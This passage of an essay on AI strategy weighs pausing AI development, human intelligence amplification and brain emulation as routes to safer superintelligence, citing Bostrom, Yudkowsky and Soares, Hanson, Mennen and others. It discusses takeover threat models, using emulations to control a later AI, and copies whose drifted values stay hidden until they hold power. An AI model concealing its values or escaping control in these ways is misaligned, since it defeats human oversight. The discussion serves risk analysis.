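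Bostrom also considers letting the length of the pause depend on tests of the system. In his model, a system fails each test with the same probability that launching it would be catastrophic. Systems that keep passing can be launched early, and systems that keep failing wait longer. The tests are good at detecting very dangerous systems, but a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would still pass four out of five tests on average.

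All this assumes that someone can choose the date and keep to it. Bostrom warns that a premature pause could make people less willing to pause when it mattered, that work could move to less scrupulous developers, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. In Gan's companion model, the longer a pause lasts, the harder it is to sustain an agreement between two countries.

### When progress itself brings safety

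Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, are more favourable to speed than either. They study technology as a whole and note that if any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is not safe. Faster progress brings protective technologies sooner. It also makes people richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

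Their argument is strongest for state risk, because faster growth shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level of technology. For step risk, they explain in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) that running dangerous experiments earlier doesn't change the total risk unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment. If it does, faster growth increases step risk and there is a best speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

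Gan's scenario can illustrate this with two changes. Suppose only a quarter of the danger at full speed is state risk, and the monthly step risk is proportional to the square of the speed, so that halving the speed halves the total step risk. Suppose also that extra time brings no extra safety knowledge. The safest takeoff would then last about 31 months, with a 70 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. A six-year takeoff would be worse than either, at 81 percent, because the extra state risk would outweigh the reduction in step risk.

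2PM goes further and calls it misguided to wait for a more stable world, because time is dangerous whenever there is any risk. This follows only if waiting brings too little protection to offset the danger. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows month by month even if AI stops improving, so delay can be very valuable. If protection came only with progress, as it largely does for Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a lab would reach each level of capability with the same protection however slowly it went. In that case, shown in the second row of the table above, the slower takeoff raises the risk to 87.5 percent.

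Bostrom's assumptions fall between these two. In his model, researchers make their fastest progress on safety only once they have the finished system, but they also need time to work with it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also doesn't imply that AI companies should hurry. Their 2024 version is about acceleration that affects every sector equally, including safety, and they accept that it can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds danger. Stopping labs from making AI more capable while safety research continues would change the balance between the two, so it could reduce the risk even if their argument about growth in general is right.

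## Making people smarter before building advanced AI

Extra time helps only if the people who have it can find the answer. In Wentworth's toy model, people who can find 80 percent of a system's problems have at most a 51 percent chance of finding three fatal ones. If smarter people could find 95 percent, the limit would be 86 percent. With twenty fatal problems, it would rise from about 1 percent to 36 percent. More time can't raise these limits. Several writers have therefore proposed delaying AI, using the time to produce smarter people, and letting them work out how to build it safely.

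### Two thresholds of ability

The cryptographer Wei Dai set out the case for intelligence amplification first in 2011:

1. Below some level of ability, people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence.
2. People today are, at best, only just able to build a dangerous one.
3. A safe superintelligence is harder to build than a dangerous one, so it would be surprising if both required the same ability.
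4. People today therefore probably fall short of what a safe one requires, and should become smarter before they try.

He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection and trying to delay AI until the resulting geniuses had grown up. Even if this went wrong, he thought, human values would be more likely to have some influence on the future. He offered the argument as an intuition. He also guessed that people of middling ability are the most likely to build a dangerous AI by accident, since less able people can't build one and more able people can avoid the mistake. If so, a small enhancement could increase the danger even though a large one would reduce it.

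One objection is that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. A species barely clever enough to invent the windmill might still build a space shuttle if its scientific tradition lasted long enough. Defenders of the argument answer that time is limited. If people could build a dangerous AI within a century, it doesn't help that they might learn to build a safe one in five centuries. The argument then depends on what people can do in the time available, which is harder to judge than what they could eventually do.

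Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, says in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that the deadline is some decades away. He thinks safe AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that are beyond everyone now alive. He wants to create many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean, which would be an IQ of about 205. Only one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so there is about a 1 in 100 chance that anyone alive today has. No IQ test can measure ability that high, and nobody knows how such people would think.

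Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the important threshold is the ability to tell whether a solution works. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves about whether they knew how to make gold. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would no longer expect an idea to work when it doesn't. They think a first attempt at superintelligence needs the kind of foresight Einstein showed when he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

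Smarter people could help a lot by rejecting more bad designs, even if they had no better ideas themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 out of every 100 proposed designs for a safe superintelligence would work. Reviewers who approve every good design and half of the bad ones would approve about 52, and fewer than one in ten of those would work. If they approved only one in a hundred of the bad designs, they would approve about 6 in total, and 84 percent of those would work.

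### Whether people can afford to wait

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued against waiting for human enhancement before working on safe AI. He compared AI to a Boeing 747 and enhancement to inflating a bird until it could carry passengers. If AI is easier, somebody will build it while everyone else waits for enhancement, and the wait could be fatal. If AI is much harder, smarter people will arrive first anyway, and early work on safe AI will have done no harm. He saw only a small range of cases in which delaying that work would help.

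Wei Dai replied that early work could do harm if dangerous AI was about as hard as enhancement and safe AI was much harder. The work would take resources away from enhancement, and its ideas would leak to developers who cared less about safety. He also pointed out that safe AI can't be easier than dangerous AI, but enhancement might be. So he thought enhancement had the better chance of arriving in time.

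This comparison leaves out the time enhanced people would need to work out how to make AI safe. Enhancing people and solving that problem would together have to take less time than developing dangerous AI, unless someone stopped its development in the meantime.

Yudkowsky had said that he wasn't confident in his position and might change jobs if someone found a safe and powerful way to enhance people. He has since changed his view, and he and Soares now call enhancement the most promising of several things to invest in after a shutdown of AI development, though they are very uncertain whether it would work. They insist on the shutdown because they think even enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against AI companies. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032.

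### Muehlhauser's five considerations

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assessed the case for amplification in 2013. He described his notes as quick sketches, but they are still useful because he gave a verdict on each of five possible effects.

| What amplification might do | Muehlhauser's verdict |
|---|---|
| Supply a large team of people with IQs above 200, if safe AI requires one | He doubted that it does. People with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably succeed in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a race |
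| Help safety alone, if only safety researchers and their supporters had it | Very hard to arrange, unless the technique had a drawback, such as a 10 percent chance of cancer, that only the most committed would accept |
| Speed up economic growth and science in general | The most important effect, and probably a bad one |
| Make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them see the danger | He was not convinced that this would help much |
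| Make designers' understanding count for more in AI development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge | Probably true, but too small an effect to change the outcome |

He suspected that if people with IQs of 130 to 170 failed, it would be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ above about 140. He knew too many very intelligent people who would welcome an AI that did nothing but maximise a mathematical measure of complexity. He also cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how a person's IQ and rationality can differ. As evidence on the other side, he said that atheism increases with IQ above 140, but when a reader could not find this in the study he had linked, he acknowledged that the study only compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones. None of this is strong evidence about people far more intelligent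 than any psychologist has tested.

One reader thought he should have asked how often a team is right when it believes it has built a safe AI. A team with IQs of 150 might be able to succeed but still be more likely than a team with IQs of 200 to miss a vital detail. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue something close to this.

Muehlhauser worried about growth because an effective technique would spread far beyond safety researchers. He leaned towards thinking that a world with slower growth has a better chance of getting safe AI, though this conclusion saddened him. Trammell and Aschenbrenner lean the other way, because growth also brings protection sooner. Another reader shared Muehlhauser's worry in 2012 and voted accordingly, but after another year's thought had no idea whether growth was good or bad for the distant future.

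### Safety has to gain more than capability

Behind the worry about growth is a condition that any case for amplification has to meet. Suppose that at today's pace people would need *C* years to build a dangerous superintelligence and *S* years to learn how to build a safe one. If amplification makes capability research *c* times faster and safety research *s* times faster, safety comes first only if:

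*s / c > S / C*

If dangerous AI is 30 years away and the safety research it requires will take 60, doubling the speed of both brings dangerous AI in 15 years and finishes the safety research in 30. When dangerous AI arrives, safety researchers have done half the work they needed to do, the same as without amplification. Benson-Tilsen also says in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) that if safety is behind, an equal speed-up leaves it behind. For safety research to finish first in this example, its speed would have to be multiplied by more than twice as much as that of capability research.

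An equal speed-up can also do harm. Legislators and voters would not work any faster, so they would have 15 years to respond instead of 30. But there would also be less time for a nuclear war or another disaster to happen first.

The later enhancement arrives, the harder the condition is to meet. In the same example, if enhancement arrives after 20 years, safety research has 40 years of work left and capability research only 10, so safety research has to gain more than four times as much as capability research. If it arrives after 25 years, safety research has to gain more than seven times as much.

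If capability research is halted, enhancement no longer has to favour safety over capabilities to be useful. Suppose governments halted capability research after 20 years. Safety researchers would need another 40 years at the ordinary pace, or 10 if enhancement made them four times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore support enhancement without showing that it favours safety in a race, but their plan depends on the halt lasting until the enhanced researchers finish.

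### Which research would gain more

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of this question. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives his reasons for thinking that amplification would reduce the risk. In part 2, he looked for every plausible way it could increase the risk. He says many of those arguments don't reflect his beliefs, but that some gave him pause.

He begins his case in favour with a reversal test, a method of argument from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so an increase would probably help. In the second part, he replies that today's level may be special because institutions have adapted to it. If many people quickly became much cleverer, governments might lose whatever ability they now have to regulate dangerous technology.

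A more specific argument is that good results require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers can try repeatedly to build a dangerous AI, because they survive each failure and can learn from it. A safe superintelligence has to work the first time, so its developers can't rely on trial and error. Greater intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps people build dangerous AI.

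The reply in the second part is that alignment needs brainpower more than capability research does but makes worse use of it. A capability researcher can run an experiment, see whether the system improved, and combine a new training method with any number of existing designs. Thousands of people can do this in parallel. In alignment, progress often means finding out why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand most of these results before they can contribute. Many important problems will also not appear until somebody builds AGI. The work takes patience, humility and a willingness to doubt one's own ideas, which correlate less with IQ than technical skill does.

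Both arguments could be right, but for different amounts of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment research gains most from a few extremely able people, while capability research also gains from large numbers of fairly able ones. A technique that raised a million children's IQs by 15 points might favour capability, while one that produced a hundred people far more able than von Neumann might favour safety. The first techniques will probably be weak, so enhancement could favour capability before it favours safety.

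Amplifying human intelligence would also affect some kinds of capability research more than others. Some research applies far more computing power to proven ideas. It depends more on money than on new ideas, and regulators can look for the large data centres it needs. Other research searches for new principles, often with ordinary computers, and is much harder to detect or even define. Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to speed up this second kind more directly. The computing-heavy kind would still benefit indirectly, because its companies could afford to recruit many of the enhanced people.

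Regulation would probably gain less than either. Much of the work is explaining the danger to policymakers, waiting for them to absorb it and negotiating between countries, and most techniques would not enhance adults who already hold office. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they write that smarter people would be better at designing treaties, professional rules and social norms. Better treaties would be valuable, but governments would still have to sign them.

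Amplification might also weaken the reasons for building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, there would be less to gain from taking a risk with AI. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement suggests that even a credible start on amplification could have this effect. Critics reply that companies are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and more capable than any person. Benson-Tilsen concedes that such a start might even make the companies hurry, for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

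### What enhanced people would choose to do

All of this assumes that enough enhanced people would want to reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares have some confidence in enhanced people's motives because people come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have essentially the same emotions and brain structure as everyone else, and other people could judge whether she was kind. They recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in well-designed institutions. They accept that such a group might try to seize power.

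The ordinary human motives of enhanced people are only limited reassurance. Critics find it inconsistent to fear machines smarter than people while trusting people with IQs above 300 and ordinary desires for status. The proposed enhancements are much smaller than that, which weakens the objection. But very able people have worked on dangerous AI despite having ordinary human motives.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't. Other estimates in the discussion went as low as 1 million, but the argument is much the same with that number. A decade ago, these people might never have thought about AI. That explanation is much less plausible now, so the commenter concluded that intelligence does little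 to improve strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and guessed that strategic competence requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would help people who had those traits, but would be a poor substitute for them.

Human enhancement could help even if only some of the enhanced people worked on safety. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI capability and 100 on safety, that progress in each field is proportional to the number of researchers, and that enhancement adds 1,000 more. Safety research speeds up by a larger factor than capability research if more than one in 21 of the newcomers choose it, because that is safety's present share. In the example where safety's speedup had to be twice as large as capability's, about 18 percent would have to choose safety.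 The required share would be higher if, as Benson-Tilsen argues, extra people are less useful in alignment than in capability research.

Selecting who receives the enhancement could guarantee a high share. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen team, but Benson-Tilsen assumes the technique would be open to everyone. He thinks restricting it to people judged to be good would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Embryo screening companies already sell genetic tests to parents who want healthier children, so a method based on embryos would be especially hard to reserve for safety researchers.

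Choosing the parents, or the people to clone, would not determine what the children wanted. One proposal was to spend $100 billion on clones of von Neumann, at $10 million each, and raise them from birth to work together towards a common goal. A critic thought reliably instilling that goal sounded more far-fetched than the cloning. The clones might also be less intelligent than von Neumann. If he was six standard deviations above the mean and half of the variation in intelligence is genetic, the clones would average only three above it, a level that about one person in 740 reaches.

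The first users might also differ from everyone else. Parents who accept a controversial technique may be unusually optimistic about technology and inclined to ignore warnings, and they might pass these attitudes on to their children. People who grew up cleverer than everyone around them could become overconfident about their ability to handle AI. If they formed a close community, they might all make the same mistake. Nobody can test these guesses until such people exist, and if the technique became common, its users would be more like the general population.

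Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger more vividly and stop. An abstract risk becomes frightening once someone understands it well enough, as when a person who knows how HIV spreads recoils from a used needle. The companies' employees would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were.

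But understanding the danger may not be enough. The laboratories in Gan's model know the exact size of the risk and race anyway, and Amodei's company keeps building AI despite his warnings. Smarter leaders would help most if they were also better at reaching an agreement that bound them all.

### What amplification would do to a takeoff

Intelligence amplification could make a takeoff start sooner if the enhanced people worked on AI capabilities, or delay it if they persuaded others to wait. Its effect on how long the takeoff lasts is less clear, because once AIs do most of the research, the pace depends mainly on the AIs, their chips and any limits that governments impose. Biological enhancement might help people make better use of an 18-month takeoff, but it would not give them more subjective time.

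The enhanced people's main advantage would be what they had learned before the takeoff began. If they had learned enough to halve the hazard three times, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's 18-month scenario would fall from 75 to 16 percent, although the takeoff would be just as fast. This assumes that their knowledge would still apply to much stronger systems.

Enhancement could reduce the risk even if it doubled the speed of both capability and safety research during the takeoff. People would reach each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as they would without enhancement, but would spend half as long there. By Gan's formula, this would halve the state risk but leave the step risk unchanged. In his scenario, where the two risks each make up half of the danger at full speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 65 percent. However, the takeoff would last only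 nine months, so governments would have half as long to react.

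## Takeoff after brain emulation

Brain emulation, unlike biological enhancement, could give people much more subjective time. Several writers have examined a scenario in which working emulations arrive before anyone has built human-level AI from scratch. The emulations take over much of the world's research, and later somebody builds an AI that surpasses them too.

Emulations could come first because copying a brain may not require understanding it. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson compares the task to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could watch what the program does and write a new one that behaves the same way, or could make the new computer imitate the old machine and run the program unchanged. To copy a brain the second way, engineers would need cheap computers, detailed brain scans and models of how each kind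 of brain cell processes signals.

Hardly anyone now expects brain emulation to arrive before AGI by default. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, human emulation is decades away without help from AGI, and forecasts for the two technologies barely overlap. The scenario matters mainly to people who hope to delay AI and want to know how to use the time.

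### Two transitions instead of one

In *The strategic picture*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three reasons to think emulations would be safer than AI built from scratch. He has doubts about all of them.

1. People already know what human minds can and can't do. But they don't know how an emulated mind would respond to attempts to improve it, and careful programmers might be able to design an AI that responded more predictably.
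2. Emulations would have human motives. However, it might take a very accurate emulation to preserve them, and people can be selfish and cruel. Even someone chosen for kindness might behave differently as a superhuman with a chance to take over the world.
3. Takeoff might be slower. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI could, so there might be less overhang, and they might surpass people only in speed and number. A slower takeoff would also make it more likely that several powers were still competing afterwards, and Bostrom doubts that this would be good.

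*Superintelligence 27*, from the reading guide to the book, adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. An emulation that almost works may be useless as an employee, so the technology could have very little effect on the economy until it fully worked.

Bostrom's main reason for caution is that people would still have to get through the arrival of AI. Mature AI would be more powerful than emulations and would make them obsolete, except as a way of preserving particular people. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, which is a reason to expect AI soon after emulation. A world of emulations would therefore lead either to AI or to a lasting halt to research.

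If *p* is the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the later arrival of AI does so in a world that has survived the first transition, the total risk is:

*p + (1 − p)q*

The table shows how small *q* would have to be for the emulation route to be safer than building AI first.

| Risk if AI comes first | Needed *q* if emulations carry a 5% risk | Needed *q* if emulations carry a 20% risk |
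|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 5.3% | impossible |
| 50% | below 47% | below 37.5% |
| 90% | below 89% | below 87.5% |

To favor the emulation route, someone who thinks that AI built by ordinary people carries a 10 percent risk would need emulations to cut that risk nearly in half, even if the arrival of emulations were itself fairly safe, while someone who puts the risk at 90 percent would need only a slight improvement. Bostrom therefore finds the route attractive only for people who are quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage AI, after allowing for any progress humanity makes in the meantime.

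### What emulations could do about AI

Bostrom expects the second transition to be less dangerous than the same transition without emulations. It should be less explosive, because the world would already contain fast digital minds, which might far outnumber biological people. The new AI would have a smaller lead over them than over us, which should make it easier to control. He gives this only moderate weight, since the gap could still be wide. The advantage would be larger if the emulations were also smarter than most people, for example because their makers had scanned the most capable people.

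Emulations that run faster than a brain could also do many years of work during a short lead. Bostrom imagines a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival whose emulations run 100,000 times as fast as a brain. If the emulations were patient, cooperative and concerned with safety, they could study how to control AI for 50,000 subjective years before any other emulations existed. If the developer used its lead to stop all rivals permanently, the emulations could take as long as they liked. Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. At a thousandfold speed-up, that lead would be 4,000 subjective years.

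These figures depend almost entirely on the speed. By the 2026 memo's estimates, an emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most about five times as fast as a person. The six-month lead would then amount to at most about two and a half years at human speed. Emulations that expensive would also be few, so neither of the conditions supposed to make the second transition less explosive would hold. Better hardware might change this, but it would also help AI.

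A team isolated from the rest of the world might waste a long lead. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern thinks that academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would very probably achieve nothing, and Bostrom's team would be isolated for 50 times as long.

Salamon described some advantages that don't require a lead. Operators could repeatedly restart a saved copy of a person, see how he behaved in a particular job, and give him only jobs in which he had proved reliable. She compared this to a panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that people might object to it on moral grounds. A dictator could use the same method to restore his subjects to their most obedient state.

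Yudkowsky has joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, because better computers make up for less clever programmers. She also argues that this trend would largely stop for emulations, because better chips would speed them up along with the AI they were watching.

### Hanson's emulation era

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes in great detail what a world of emulations might be like, assuming that they are cheap, markets are competitive and governments regulate little. Employers copy the most productive few hundred or thousand people as often as needed, and wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation. Biological people can no longer earn a living, but as a group they own enough to become rich very quickly. The typical emulation runs at 1,000 times human speed.

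In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says the era may last only a year or two, "after which something else may happen, I know not what." An emulation running at the typical speed would experience that as 1,000 to 2,000 years. He expects an emulation to have a useful career of about a subjective century before its mind becomes too inflexible, so the era could fit ten to twenty successive careers.

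Hanson said in a talk on the book that he gets these numbers by extending the history of economic growth. Output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 67-fold. A similar jump would make output double every month, about 180 times faster than now. Two jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, and even weaker evidence for how long the next era would last. Hanson also supports the doubling time by arguing that a modern factory could produce its own mass in goods within a few weeks, and that factories in an emulation economy could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

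Whether this takeoff is slow depends on how fast the observer's mind runs. Biological people would see output grow about 4,000-fold in a year. An emulation running at the typical speed would experience one doubling every 83 subjective years, or growth of less than 1 percent a year, slower than the world economy grows today. Hanson expects that much slower emulations would see their jobs change before their careers end.

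He also expects the emulation economy to double many times before anyone writes human-level AI software, and thinks that such an AI would then be quite unlikely to improve explosively in one place and take over the world. This relies on his judgement that AI research would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived, which now looks doubtful because AI has advanced so much since 2016. If only ten years of thinking remained, emulations at the typical speed could do it in under four days, plus the time needed for experiments.

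Even if Hanson is right about the order of the two transitions, biological governments would face both within about two years. Emulations would have plenty of subjective time between the transitions, but little reason to spend it on AI safety in the economy Hanson describes. They work perhaps 12 hours a day for near-subsistence wages, mostly as copies that end or retire within hours of their creation. Bostrom's patient researchers would need an employer rich enough, and far enough ahead of its competitors, to ignore market pressure.

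### Selecting better copies

Hanson thinks emulations could not improve themselves very much. He expects engineers to find a limited set of useful tweaks, but thinks brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them. Salamon agreed that a brain looks like badly organised software, but replied that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that experimenters could do the same and instantly copy any that worked.

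Alex Mennen built an argument about takeoff on this possibility. He wrote that he had seen no analysis that combined emulations coming first with an intelligence explosion, then added a correction saying that he had apparently failed at searching the literature. Bostrom, for one, had already described the second transition. Mennen's own contribution was to work out how emulations might start an explosion by themselves:

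1. Experimenters make many copies of an emulation, each with small changes to its brain. They test the copies, keep the most intelligent ones and repeat the process.
2. This could raise intelligence a long way without anyone understanding why a change helped.
3. For the same reason, the changes would probably alter what the copies cared about. This *value drift* is the main danger, and a careless project would probably end with a superintelligence hostile or indifferent to people.
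4. At some point the copies would be clever enough to work out how to improve themselves without much further drift.
5. The outcome therefore depends on how far their values have moved by then.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of selection carries a 2 percent chance of a serious, unnoticed change in values. The original values would then have a 36 percent chance of surviving 50 rounds, or 82 percent if the copies learned to prevent further drift after ten. Mennen suggested long gaps between rounds, so that each generation could improve the method before using it. Experimenters could also stop after a modest gain in intelligence and let the improved people design a safe AI from scratch.

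Testing might slow the process down. The only known way to find out whether someone can solve very hard problems is to give them time to try. If each test took a subjective year and the copies ran at 1,000 times human speed, a round would take about nine hours and 50 rounds would take 18 days. Biological people would have those 18 days to notice that something was wrong, while other emulations running at the same speed would have 50 subjective years. Mennen counted this as a significant advantage over AI built from scratch. Emulations could also monitor that kind of AI better than people can, but it need not improve at a pace set by human-style tests.

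The 50 years help only if outsiders can both watch and stop the experiment. A quick test that predicted ability well would also shorten that period. Tests of ability don't measure values, so a copy could solve every problem in its year and show only decades later, in a position of power, that it no longer cared about anyone else.

Going slowly also requires everyone with the technology to do the same, because a project that skipped tests would pull ahead. Mennen therefore thought that strict regulation or a monopoly would be safer than wide access. But a monopoly would bring back the danger that its owner might seize power.

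He nevertheless concluded that emulation is probably the safer route, partly because it allows for partial failure. He thought AI built from scratch would almost certainly lead either to the best achievable future or to extinction, whereas an emulation whose values had shifted somewhat might produce something in between. He also thought an outcome worse than extinction was slightly more likely with emulations than with other AI, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

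### Drift that nobody chooses

Values could change even if nobody tried to make emulations smarter. An emulation has to learn as well as think, so its makers need to know the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. The 2026 memo compares the likely effect of getting these rules slightly wrong to that of long-term drug use. The emulation would still be recognisable as the original person, but its personality and emotional reactions would be different. A test lasting a few minutes would not detect these changes.

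Competition could change the population's values even if no brain were altered, because employers would choose which people to copy. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* examines pressures that favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy willing to stop existing after an afternoon's work would cost employers less than one that wants a retirement, so such willing copies could come to dominate the population. Salamon warned that copies of a single person might take over the world's hardware by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking.

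Some people doubt that gradual drift would be a loss. Modern people care less about honour than the ancient Greeks did, but they feel that they have changed their minds rather than lost their values. Others reply that a future full of things nobody today would value is just as bad by present standards, however comfortable the change felt. Bostrom once described one such possible future, in which competition leaves only endless, repetitive work on tiny improvements to some measure of output.

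### Who would go first

The first people to become emulations might be a poor choice for such a delicate job. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain, and the emulation might not work, so the volunteers will be people willing to take extreme risks. Anyone who then ran selection experiments on herself would have to be willing to create many psychologically damaged copies, because most changes to a brain make it worse. Mennen pointed out that both conditions would tend to exclude cautious people. People who worry about AI safety are unusually keen on emulation, which would partly offset this effect.

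One suggested remedy is to scan the frozen brains of people who arranged to be preserved after death, starting with those who were worried about AI. Another is to use embryo selection first and emulate some of the people it produces. That would provide some of the extra intelligence while creating far fewer damaged minds, though the children would have to grow up first. Both would require some control over which project succeeded first.

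Critics also point out that thinking faster doesn't make people wiser, and that power has corrupted many people who seemed decent without it. One proposed safeguard is to emulate a large and varied group, perhaps a thousand people, so that the decent majority can restrain anyone who turns out to be dangerous. This would work better if emulations were hard to copy, because otherwise one member with enough stolen hardware could quickly make enough copies of themselves to become the majority.

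### Brain-like AI might arrive first

An attempt to build emulations might instead produce *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without copying any particular brain. Bostrom expects it to be more dangerous than AI built from scratch, because engineers could piece it together from parts they didn't understand. Unlike an emulation, it would not have human motives by default. On this ranking, a government that pushed for emulation, the best of the three, might get neuromorphic AI, the worst, when it could have had AI built from scratch by doing nothing.

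Gwern made a stronger version of this objection in a 2020 comment on Mennen's argument. Before researchers can scan and run a whole brain, they will have scanned parts of many brains. AI developers could train systems to imitate the recorded activity, much as they train language models to imitate text. Anyone who expects emulations to come first has to explain what people will do with such expensive data in the decades before the first complete emulation. Gwern thought the resulting AI could arrive years or decades before that emulation, and it would not be a copy of any particular person.

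Mennen answered that evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of real neurons, so the wiring might be of little use to people working with artificial neurons. He conceded that he had not considered training AI on brain activity directly.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends the objection to partial success in general. On this view, a true human emulation would be worth its risks, but solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would mostly help people who build AI. Even a very accurate model of a single neuron, which can't talk or think, could be useful to them. Emulation researchers might try to skip the hardest parts by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, but this would weaken the reason for trusting the result, because it is easier to train a system to be useful than to make it human in all the ways that matter.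 The emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become alien as its artificial learning rules took over.

A secret project that released nothing until it had finished would avoid the problem, but the work is probably too large to keep secret. The essay allows that mapping the connections between neurons may be safe if nobody also works out the brain's learning rules. It also allows that racing to complete an emulation might make sense if another group had already discovered those rules but not yet used them to build a dangerous AI.

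This objection is stronger the more AI developers still need to learn from the brain. Progress in today's leading systems has come mainly from computing power and huge collections of text and other data, with little help from brain scans. The spillover therefore seems less important than it did when Bostrom wrote, at least if present methods continue to work. This should not reassure people who favour emulation, because developers who don't need brain data will also finish sooner. The spillover would be most dangerous under a ban on large training runs, because a more efficient design borrowed from the brain could let a developer evade the ban.

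### Which part of the technology should come last

Brain emulation requires computers, brain scans and models of brain cells, and people who have considered how to speed it up disagree about which to work on. Mennen preferred scanning because he thought better models of neurons would do more than better scans to help brain-like AI. Salamon thought the most likely bottleneck was computational neuroscience, which would supply the models, and that this made it a natural place for extra funding. She warned, though, that progress on any of the three could speed up brain-like AI.

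Hanson also recommends work on cell models, for a different reason. If cell models were the last of the required technologies to arrive, computers and scans would already be available, and a sudden discovery could give a few people emulations before anyone else was prepared. If computers came last, everyone would see emulations coming, and many organisations would acquire them at about the same time.

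Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, reached the compatible conclusion that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. They were less confident that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them would also help, by giving the world a larger population of emulations at the start.

None of this advice resolves the conflict between easing the first transition, to emulations, and easing the second, to AI. Finishing the cell models early makes the arrival of emulations smoother but gives AI developers more to borrow. Slow processors also make the first transition gentler, but they remove the emulations' main advantage in the second, which is speed. At a tenth of human speed, a six-month lead would amount to 18 subjective days.

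Eckersley and Sandberg also thought much depends on computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors from thieves, and developing it openly makes it safer. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness may make matters worse. They tentatively favoured open research. The attack on Hugging Face makes the pessimistic case more plausible than it was in 2014. Thieves who broke into an emulation's computer could steal the emulated person, and Hanson expects most emulations to live in fear of being copied and enslaved.

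Bostrom did see one practical advantage in emulation, which is that it can't surprise the world as a new idea in AI could. It needs scanning facilities, image processing and years of laborious modelling, so in 2014 he was confident it was at least 15 or 20 years away. Extra funding for emulation can therefore make a difference only if AI comes late. He thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about controlling AI, was not too worried about brain-like AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

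AI progress since then has made the last of these conditions much harder to meet. According to the 2026 memo, funding emulation now would be valuable mainly if a worldwide moratorium held AI back until the technology was ready and the emulations could then greatly reduce the danger. The memo rates both as unlikely.

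## Whether a slowdown could last until enhancement arrives

A moratorium that waited for brain emulation, or for a generation of smarter children to grow up, would probably have to last decades. Most proposed slowdowns are much shorter. Amodei wants a year or two, and the most detailed plan for a longer slowdown delays superintelligence by about ten years. Enhancement can arrive in time only if its development speeds up a great deal or rival governments can keep an agreement for much longer than ten years.

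### How far each technology has come

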